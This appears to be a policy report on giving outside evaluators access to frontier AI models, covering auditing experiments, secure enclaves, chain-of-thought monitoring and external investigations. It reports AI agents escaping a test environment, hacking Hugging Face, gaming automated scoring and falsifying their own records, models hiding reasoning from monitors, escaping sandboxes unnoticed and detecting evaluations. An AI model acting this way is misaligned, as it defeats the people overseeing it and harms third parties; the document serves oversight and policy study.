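Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how far an auditor can make up for a lack of one resource with another. They varied model access, data (the number of queries) and compute (the size of the tool that analyses the answers).

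The researchers start with a question whose true answer they already know, such as how unfairly a given model treats two groups. They choose a score for how close an auditor's estimate is to that answer. Then they build the auditor, a small neural network called a probe that makes the estimate from whatever information it is given. They train and test probes at every combination of the three resources and keep the best score for each combination.

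*P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*) is that best score for access level *ℓ*, *n* queries and a probe with *p* parameters. A level curve connects combinations with the same score, like a contour line on a map. If a curve runs from high access with little data to low access with plenty of data, an auditor can trade access for data or data for access. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve the audit. The scores are lower bounds, since a better method might score higher with the same resources.

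They applied this to three audit tasks:

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is the reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, summary of token probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
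| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

Data and compute mattered more than access for measuring fairness. Larger probes cut the average error in the estimated gap between the groups by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe had at least about 10,000 parameters. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs.

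The manipulation task simulates a dishonest developer. When the auditor sends a query, the developer finds a similar input on which the model gives the opposite prediction with about the same confidence, and reports the model's answer to that input instead. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

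An auditor who saw only the predictions stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

In the lie detection task, the language models were told either to answer truthfully or to deceive, then labelled statements as true or false. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer where it otherwise gave the right one. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

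Here, letting the auditor see the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 without hidden layers but only 0.06 with them. Without hidden layers, 3,000 transcripts gave a score of 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 from 100 transcripts and one layer. Using both one layer and 3,000 transcripts gave 0.98. With all the transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

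The averages hide large differences between models. From the reply text alone, probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so full access helped much more on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where enough data could make up for the missing hidden layers. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore be too strict or too lax for another.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and compute can substitute for one another in some audit tasks, and that rules should specify all three for each purpose. Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access don't appear to be substitutable, and give backdoors as an example. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because more data and compute help an auditor extract information from what is visible, as in the fairness task, but can't supply information that the visible part doesn't contain, as when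 the auditor sees only predictions in the manipulation task.

A provider that refuses internal access could cite this research to justify offering a larger query budget instead. That may be a good offer for a fairness audit, but extra queries help very little in detecting manipulated answers unless the evaluator can see more than the predictions.

### How far these results carry over to frontier models

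Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five input numbers and three hidden layers. Their results show why a given kind of access might help, but an evaluator can't use them to estimate how many queries or layers a frontier model requires. The third task used language models of up to 72 billion parameters, but only for one type of audit on benchmark data.

None of the tasks measured dangerous capabilities, such as help with making a biological weapon, though these are much of what evaluators are meant to test under the Code. The experiments measured compute by the size of the probe, but evaluators of frontier models use most of their compute running the model itself, often for hours at a time. The access levels went no further than reading hidden layers and didn't cover fine-tuning, changing activations or studying the weights and training data, so the experiments may understate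 the value of white-box access.

Researchers also trained the probes on thousands of correctly labeled examples, while an evaluator who suspects a new model of deception usually has few confirmed lies to train on. The level curves show the best of 64 runs, chosen by test-set score, so the probes look somewhat better than an auditor could expect from a single attempt.

The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues tested did worst on unfamiliar lies, which included denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, and giving a different answer under such pressure than in neutral conditions. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. For the changed answers, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. More transcripts often lowered scores slightly, and for the changed answers so did more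 access, possibly because the probes learned details specific to the lies in their training data.

When lies are rare, even a fairly accurate detector flags mostly honest replies. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector catches 90% of lies but wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. It will flag about 55 honest replies for every lie it catches, so someone still has to read the flagged replies.

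### What an evaluator needs besides the model

Charnock and colleagues point out that the public version's safeguards interfere with testing and that its query limits can make results statistically weak. Evaluators therefore need a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. They also need to be able to turn the input and output filters on and off. If the helpful-only version can design a working attack and the public version refuses, the evaluator knows that safety depends on the refusal and can try to get around it.

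The provider's documents help evaluators explain a test result. If a model fails a virology test, evaluators need to know whether the provider removed virology from the training data or only instructed the model not to discuss it. They also need to know which tools the released product will have, because the software around a model can change its performance considerably. With the provider's own test results, they can look for gaps and contradictions.

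The amount of detail companies give outside evaluators about their internal tests can vary widely. At the lower end, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. At the upper end, an evaluator would get full reports and transcripts, and could check whether the company's testers had tried hard enough.

Evaluators also need transcripts of their own tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). A model may appear to solve a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test, and evaluators can't tell the difference from scores alone.

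How much of this access evaluators can use depends on how much time they have. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can run existing benchmarks and basic attacks, but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, far short of the Code's 20 business days. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers reported getting far less time before release, and rising computing costs were also putting pressure on evaluators.

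Longer evaluations delay the product and give the provider more time to change the model, so the version evaluators test in week one may differ from the one it releases after week four. Deeper access, such as to token probabilities, can save some time by reducing the number of runs. But extra documents are of little use to a team that has only five days and no time to read them.

### Access Levels for the Code

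Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels to give "appropriate" a concrete meaning. Each level combines model access, information and time, and includes everything in the level before it. They match the levels, in order, to three standards that the Code mentions: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, helpful-only version, versions from during training, visible reasoning, filters on or off | Token probabilities, sampling settings, fine-tuning on own data, filter responses | Full access to activations and gradients, fine-tuning with own objective, direct access to filters |
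| Information | Outline of training topics, system prompt, tools, statements about internal tests, safeguard performance | Detailed test methods, non-public tool settings | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Code standard | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
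| Possible use | Minor updates or low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

Level 1 is more demanding than the label "black-box" suggests. The evaluators who had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had too little time to meet even this lowest level. Charnock and colleagues regard Level 1 as the minimum under the Code. They consider Level 2 clearly feasible for companies because they expect ordinary technical and legal safeguards to handle most of the added security risk.

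Charnock and colleagues' reading of the Code involves some inference. The Code also gives evaluators access to the model's visible reasoning for monitoring after release, and the researchers argue that evaluators should get the same access before release because the costs and risks are similar. That is plausible, but a provider could answer that the drafters included this access in only one of the two provisions. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement and that they relied on public information about current practice.

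White-box access ranks as "more innovative" partly because no company had granted it to outsiders. Tying the levels to industry practice in this way could also let companies keep white-box access out of the normal standard by continuing to refuse it. The scale has no row for the number of queries or the computing budget. A team with Level 3 access and money for 200 runs might learn less about a rare failure than a Level 1 team with money for 30,000.

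The levels are still useful for describing access. The AI Office learns far more from "the evaluator had Level 1 model access, Level 2 information and eight working days" than from "the evaluator had appropriate access", and it can compare two Model Reports more easily.

### Visible reasoning is becoming weaker evidence

Level 1 relies heavily on chain of thought, the visible text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Evaluators can read this text without access to the model's weights. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and AISI, described it as a unique but imperfect opportunity to spot an intention to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) described monitoring it as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

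By May 2026, AISI researchers were warning that such methods might not last. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems could become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. On 2 December the institute published results from its pre-release tests of frontier models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

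A Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing down any working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used different tasks and gave a similar estimate, probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the tasks were nearly too easy for Astra to give a precise figure. If a model can do this much without writing, the steps an evaluator most wants to read may never appear in the text.

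AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test used explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models do this in normal use. OpenAI has seen a related change in its own tests. According to its model card for Astra, as quoted by The Stack, the visible reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves, and is sometimes empty.

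The trend may well continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining and some changes in model design to stronger reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI expects both abilities to make more capable models harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

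Another AISI experiment gives an idea of what a monitor can miss when it sees a model's actions but not its reasoning. Models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

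The tests also revealed a problem with sampling. In 96% of runs in one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its answers to test queries don't represent its behavior in ordinary use, so 30,000 clean answers don't support the 95% figure.

A right to read the chain of thought therefore guarantees less than it used to, because a provider could hand over every word and still give the evaluator very little evidence. The Code does make some of this decline visible to the regulator. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that the Code turns the 2025 paper's request for companies to report on monitorability into a filing to the AI Office. A rule could go further by giving evaluators more internal access the less a model's written reasoning reveals in tests.

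Internal access wouldn't fully make up for the loss, though, at least with current methods. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained on activations did well on familiar lies but poorly on new ones, and an evaluator of an unreleased model has to expect new ones. Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff quoted by The Stack, said that monitoring the chain of thought has "no good substitute now".

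## How can access be given without leaking secrets or weights?

Deeper access lets evaluators find more, but it also increases what they could leak or have stolen. Providers worry most about their weights, because a thief who copies them can run the model without safeguards, and the provider can't take the copy back. A competitor could use leaked training methods or designs to build a similar model. Training data and chat logs can contain personal data. And an evaluator who publishes a working jailbreak may help attackers.

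A model shared with outside researchers has leaked at least once. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Most tests don't require sending out the weights, as Meta did, so the leak is a better argument against giving away copies than against deep access.

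### Which access creates which risk

Hurel and her co-authors wrote their report for a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access would help someone cause each kind of harm. These are its ratings for five of the harms, with a dash where it gives none:

| Access to | Model theft | Copying the method | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leak |
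|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| System settings | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – |
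| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

"High" means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. It doesn't mean that the harm is likely. For example, queries get a "high" for bypassing safeguards, but every customer can send queries once a model is released, so an evaluator who tests the public version adds little risk. Testing a version without safeguards adds more.

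Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access overall, because an attacker could plant a backdoor. But their ratings don't distinguish between the model customers use and a separate test copy. If evaluators fine-tune a copy that the provider later deletes, their changes never reach a customer.

The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted some experts individually. In all, 39 people from AI companies, evaluation organisations, cybersecurity, government and civil society contributed. They commented on successive drafts of the matrix. Participants and other specialists reviewed the report in early 2026. Google supported the project financially.

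This method is good for listing what could go wrong and agreeing on terms. It can't show how often these things happen, and the report doesn't say how closely the experts agreed on each rating. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical. Apart from LLaMA, their real-world examples mostly involve criminals, insiders, contractors or ordinary users. A provider can use the matrix to decide what to protect, but it is weak evidence that a particular evaluator is too dangerous to be given access.

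### Testing on the provider's premises

The oldest solution is to have evaluators work on the provider's site. The provider vets them, gives them a computer on a network with no outside connection, and logs what they do. Before they leave, someone checks the notes and results they want to take with them. Hurel and colleagues recommend several of these measures, including staff screening, session logs and systems that block data exports.

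Evaluators can read internal documents and question engineers this way, as well as test the model. Because the tests run on the provider's machines, the provider can also learn a lot about them. The Code forbids the provider to store or analyse the tests without permission, but the evaluator has to trust that it complies.

Such arrangements require rooms, travel and staff time from both sides, and *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) considers them hard to scale. Evaluators can still remember what they saw, so some trade secrets remain exposed. A provider could also use the exit check to hold back an embarrassing finding by calling it confidential.

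### A restricted remote interface

With a remote interface, the weights stay on the provider's servers and the evaluator sends requests over an encrypted connection. The server checks the evaluator's identity, runs only operations on an agreed list, and returns the results. The list might allow fine-tuning on the evaluator's data or reading the activations of certain layers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) includes restricted interfaces among its options for deep access, along with on-site testing, enclaves and legal safeguards.

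Limiting how much data the interface releases protects the weights fairly well. A model with 744 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 744 gigabytes. At one gigabyte a day, even a thief who could extract the weights directly would need about two years. But the same limit can also hinder evaluators. In a model with 8,192 two-byte activations per layer, reading one layer for a million tokens produces about 16 gigabytes. The provider could instead run the evaluator's lie detector on its own servers and return one score per reply.

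Once the interface exists, each extra evaluator costs relatively little. But the provider can see every prompt, and the evaluator can't be sure which model answered. Goyal and colleagues simulated that uncertainty with their dishonest developer. Stolen passwords and accounts left open after the work ends are also a danger. Someone with enough queries can also train an imitation of the model on its answers without seeing the weights.

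A remote set-up can also protect data about users. In a 2023 pilot that Beers and Toner describe, the video platform Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server running software from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools. Outside researchers wrote their analysis code using invented data. Dailymotion reviewed the code and the research question, ran the code on the real data and returned the answer. Without seeing the underlying data, the researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos. However, Dailymotion knew exactly what they were asking and could have refused.

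### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area inside a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a key that it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown. It also signs a fingerprint of the software loaded in the enclave, using a second key that traces back to secrets the manufacturer built into the chip. Before sending data to the enclave, anyone can check that this fingerprint matches the one they expect, a process called attestation.

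The evaluator receives only the results that both sides have agreed to release. The provider may see the test code but not the questions.

Anthropic, AISI and OpenMined tested a secure enclave in 2024, replacing the secret material with public stand-ins, GPT-2 (an old, small model) and five rows of a biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. At that pace, an evaluator who revised a test 30 times would need more than 13 hours of joint preparation and approval. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

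A larger trial in 2026 gave the evaluator access to a model's internals. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight graphics processors in confidential mode and recorded its activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that confidential mode added 33–38% to the running time. They work for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave platform. In ordinary use, confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by only about 7%. Most of the difference arose because the recording tool makes the processor work step by step, and every step involves encrypted traffic. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect a better tool to recover some of the lost time.

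That result weakens the objection in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) that such techniques needed significant efficiency gains before they would suit frontier models. A slowdown of a third is tolerable for most tests. But GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the trial didn't show that a company would trust an enclave with weights it wanted to keep secret.

Enclaves have also had security holes. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype for verifiable safety tests, lists several kinds of attack, including side channels, where an attacker infers secrets from traces such as timing. Checking the software also takes a lot of work. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, needed ten consultants and 100 person-days to review Google's Private AI Compute, and the review excluded the underlying confidential computing platform. Checking the software for a single evaluation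 should take less work, since Private AI Compute is a full commercial service.

### Cryptographic tools

Cryptography can reduce this need to trust hardware. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data. The evaluator encrypts its questions, the provider runs the model on them without being able to read them, and the evaluator decrypts the answers. In secure multi-party computation, each side splits its data into random-looking pieces, and their computers exchange intermediate results from which neither side can reconstruct the other's data.

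Zero-knowledge proofs help prevent a provider from secretly answering an evaluator's questions with a different model. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its weights and later proves, without revealing the weights, that a particular answer came from the weights with that fingerprint. The provider still sees the question unless the two sides use another tool to hide it.

All three methods are far too slow for routine tests of the largest models, so for now they suit small models or single steps of an evaluation. They also can't stop an evaluator from learning about the model from its answers, or from publishing a dangerous answer.

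For chat logs, differential privacy is more practical. It adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's records are in the data. Averages over large groups remain reliable, but the noise can hide rare events that a safety evaluator may be looking for.

### A secret test on a secret model

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 unpublished questions about biological weapons and wants to put them to an unreleased model. If the evaluator uses the provider's interface, the provider receives the questions and might train on them, even by accident. If the provider sends the evaluator its weights, the questions stay secret but the weights may leak.

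| Method | Hides the questions from the provider | Hides the weights from the evaluator | Shows which weights answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own systems | No | Yes | No |
| Evaluator's copy of the weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes | Yes |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes | No |
| Secure enclave | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Homomorphic encryption solves both halves of the secrecy problem on paper, but at this scale only the enclave is practical. Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a proprietary model in August 2026, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure:

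1. One side starts an enclave in the cloud. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Each side checks the signed fingerprint of the enclave's software.
3. The provider uploads its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads its questions and test code, all over encrypted connections.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets, as long as an automatic check confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
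5. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

In a pilot evaluation, AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about harmful content in the local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. The technical report gives no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure, not Gemini's safety.

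The protection was also incomplete. AVERI couldn't check all of Google's code, because Google would have had to rewrite proprietary parts of it, which was too much work for the project. AVERI accepted this gap. Google's cloud also hosted the enclave, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave keeps out its host only if the host and the chip maker don't work together, and here the host was Google, whose model was being tested. AVERI still had to trust Google, though with less than if it had sent the prompts through an ordinary interface. Another company could host the enclave, as Microsoft did in the 2024 trial.

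Even a perfect enclave shows only which weights answered the questions. The provider could still release different weights, unless someone compares the tested model's fingerprint with that of the released one. Because Google couldn't read the responses, it would learn of a dangerous answer only if the evaluator reported it. Hurel and colleagues suggest contracts that require evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours. Such a contract could also settle what the evaluator may publish and when, which an enclave can't control.

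### A reason to refuse, or to choose the form?

Beers and Toner argued in February 2025 that security, privacy and intellectual property were no longer "conclusive excuses" for refusing outside researchers. They based this bold conclusion on a trial with GPT-2 and five rows of data. The evidence has since improved. One pilot has protected a company's real model and an evaluator's real test, and another has read activations from a very large model. No published pilot has yet done both with one of the most capable closed models.

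For most tests, security is a reason to choose the form of access carefully. Refusal is reasonable if an evaluator wants to take the weights away, can't protect its own systems, or could answer the same question with less access. A provider that allows only queries should be able to say what leak it fears and explain why a test copy, an output limit or an enclave wouldn't prevent it.

The AI Office, if it has enough security experts, should make the final decision on whether a test is too great a security risk. The provider benefits when a test doesn't happen, and the evaluator doesn't suffer all the harm from a theft. The AI Office is a better judge than either because the law binds it to confidentiality and a provider can show it evidence that would be unsafe to show an evaluator. Under the Code, the provider decides first and the AI Office can object afterwards. In the deployments that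 Beers and Toner reviewed, the owner could reject any question, and they want legislation to back important research that owners would rather decline. Evaluators should report which tests the restrictions ruled out, so that nobody assumes the model passed them.

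## What have outside checks of frontier models achieved so far?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices to investigate a security breach by its AI agents. In July, agents that the company was testing for hacking skills got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. OpenAI found out only a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

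### Six days at OpenAI

Two of the three researchers worked for METR, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, on contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the seven questions they agreed on with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July.

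The agreement excluded questions about whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the breach went, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The researchers could therefore explain what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had been careless or how likely a repeat was.

Within those limits their access was good, and it improved as they pointed out gaps. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit it supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The researchers also received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. To check for missing records, they picked 100 messages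 at random and looked for each sender's transcript. They estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

The investigators couldn't query the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That precaution is understandable, but it prevented the investigators from changing one condition, such as the wording of the instructions, to see whether the model would still attack.

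The records were enough to establish the main events. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but went ahead. Some also experimented with falsifying their own records, and the researchers estimated that roughly 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsified entries they found were small and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out that agents had tampered with other records without being detected.

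The researchers had only six days to study the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. They had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself accounted for about 5% of the attackers. It made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no case of it lying but weren't confident they would have noticed. A rival company's model would have avoided this conflict of interest but would have exposed OpenAI's unredacted records to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's premises might be a better choice next time.

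METR took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also depends on companies' willingness to give it access. The researchers acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. The researchers' private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR states at the top of the public report that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions. Readers can't check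 this, but METR would have had to withhold or change the statement if OpenAI had cut something important without acknowledging it.

Goyal and colleagues call this the sole external investigation of the breach, though OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's frontier AI law did not require the breach to be reported, because it defines reportable incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk. OpenAI agreed to the external investigation voluntarily, and could have offered narrower terms or refused.

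### A second opinion on Astra's cyber rating

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities itself, and "Critical" is the highest rating. According to OpenAI, a model qualifies in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks for them, all without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this rating. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in the system card released with them on 17 November.

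Two weeks later the UK's AI Security Institute published a test that bears on this rating. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network that staff built for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. They took advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and had experts review the security design. In earlier simulations the institute had planted a weak route for models to find, but this time it planted none. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the aim as seeing whether a model could find and exploit a way in by itself.

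GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of about $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429; a technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run, though the institute notes that more time or different prompting might have helped.

Twelve successes in 12 independent runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, with 95% confidence. The figure says nothing about other networks, and the institute tested only one. It also lists reasons why the task was easier than a real attack:

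- nobody was watching the network and responding to the intrusion;
- a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute intended;
- the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, although this also left fewer ways in.

The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what an ordinary customer can do. The institute concludes that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. That seems right for the ability to plan and carry out a complete attack, though there is some doubt about how well "hardened" describes a network without defenders.

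*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, is more informative about flaws in real systems. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol security problems in real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the problems labelled hard and Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the most difficult category. Success rates on the simulated network no longer distinguished the two Astra models, while Irregular's test could still measure a stronger model.

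The AI Security Institute's test did well on most of the five conditions for an outside check. The institute had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off. It is a government body, so it doesn't depend on OpenAI's fees, and it designed the test itself. It disclosed its own configuration error along with the result. The institute is highly competent at running such tests, but not perfect. It has published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by agents during one of its routine cyber tests, and on 1 October it described security improvements it had made and work still to do.

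The consequences for OpenAI are harder to identify. The company had announced the rating before the institute published. It also told The Guardian that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for users who want broader access, but there is no public evidence that the institute's findings prompted this. The effect was clearer outside the company, where the National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

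This was also the easier kind of rating to check, because one success proves that a model has an ability, whereas failing a test is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Companies also save money and time by rating a model too low, because a low rating requires fewer safeguards. Outside tests are therefore most needed where a company has concluded that its model is not dangerous.

A capability rating also leaves out how a model tends to behave and how well its safeguards work. In September the institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Two months later, the US Government Accountability Office found that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop its investigators from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks, according to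 *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026).

### Reviewing a company's argument

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that a particular risk is low. The Code's duty to use external evaluators doesn't cover such reviews.

The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge what the redactions would hide from the public. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk.

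Anthropic revised its sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, during METR's review. METR (2026) assessed a version dated 11 February and another it received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the March version. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would help in some places.

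The sharpest disagreement came in May. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about use of the model. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim:

- The survey had too few respondents, and the wording and answer options made its results weak evidence about the overall level of risk.
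- Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".
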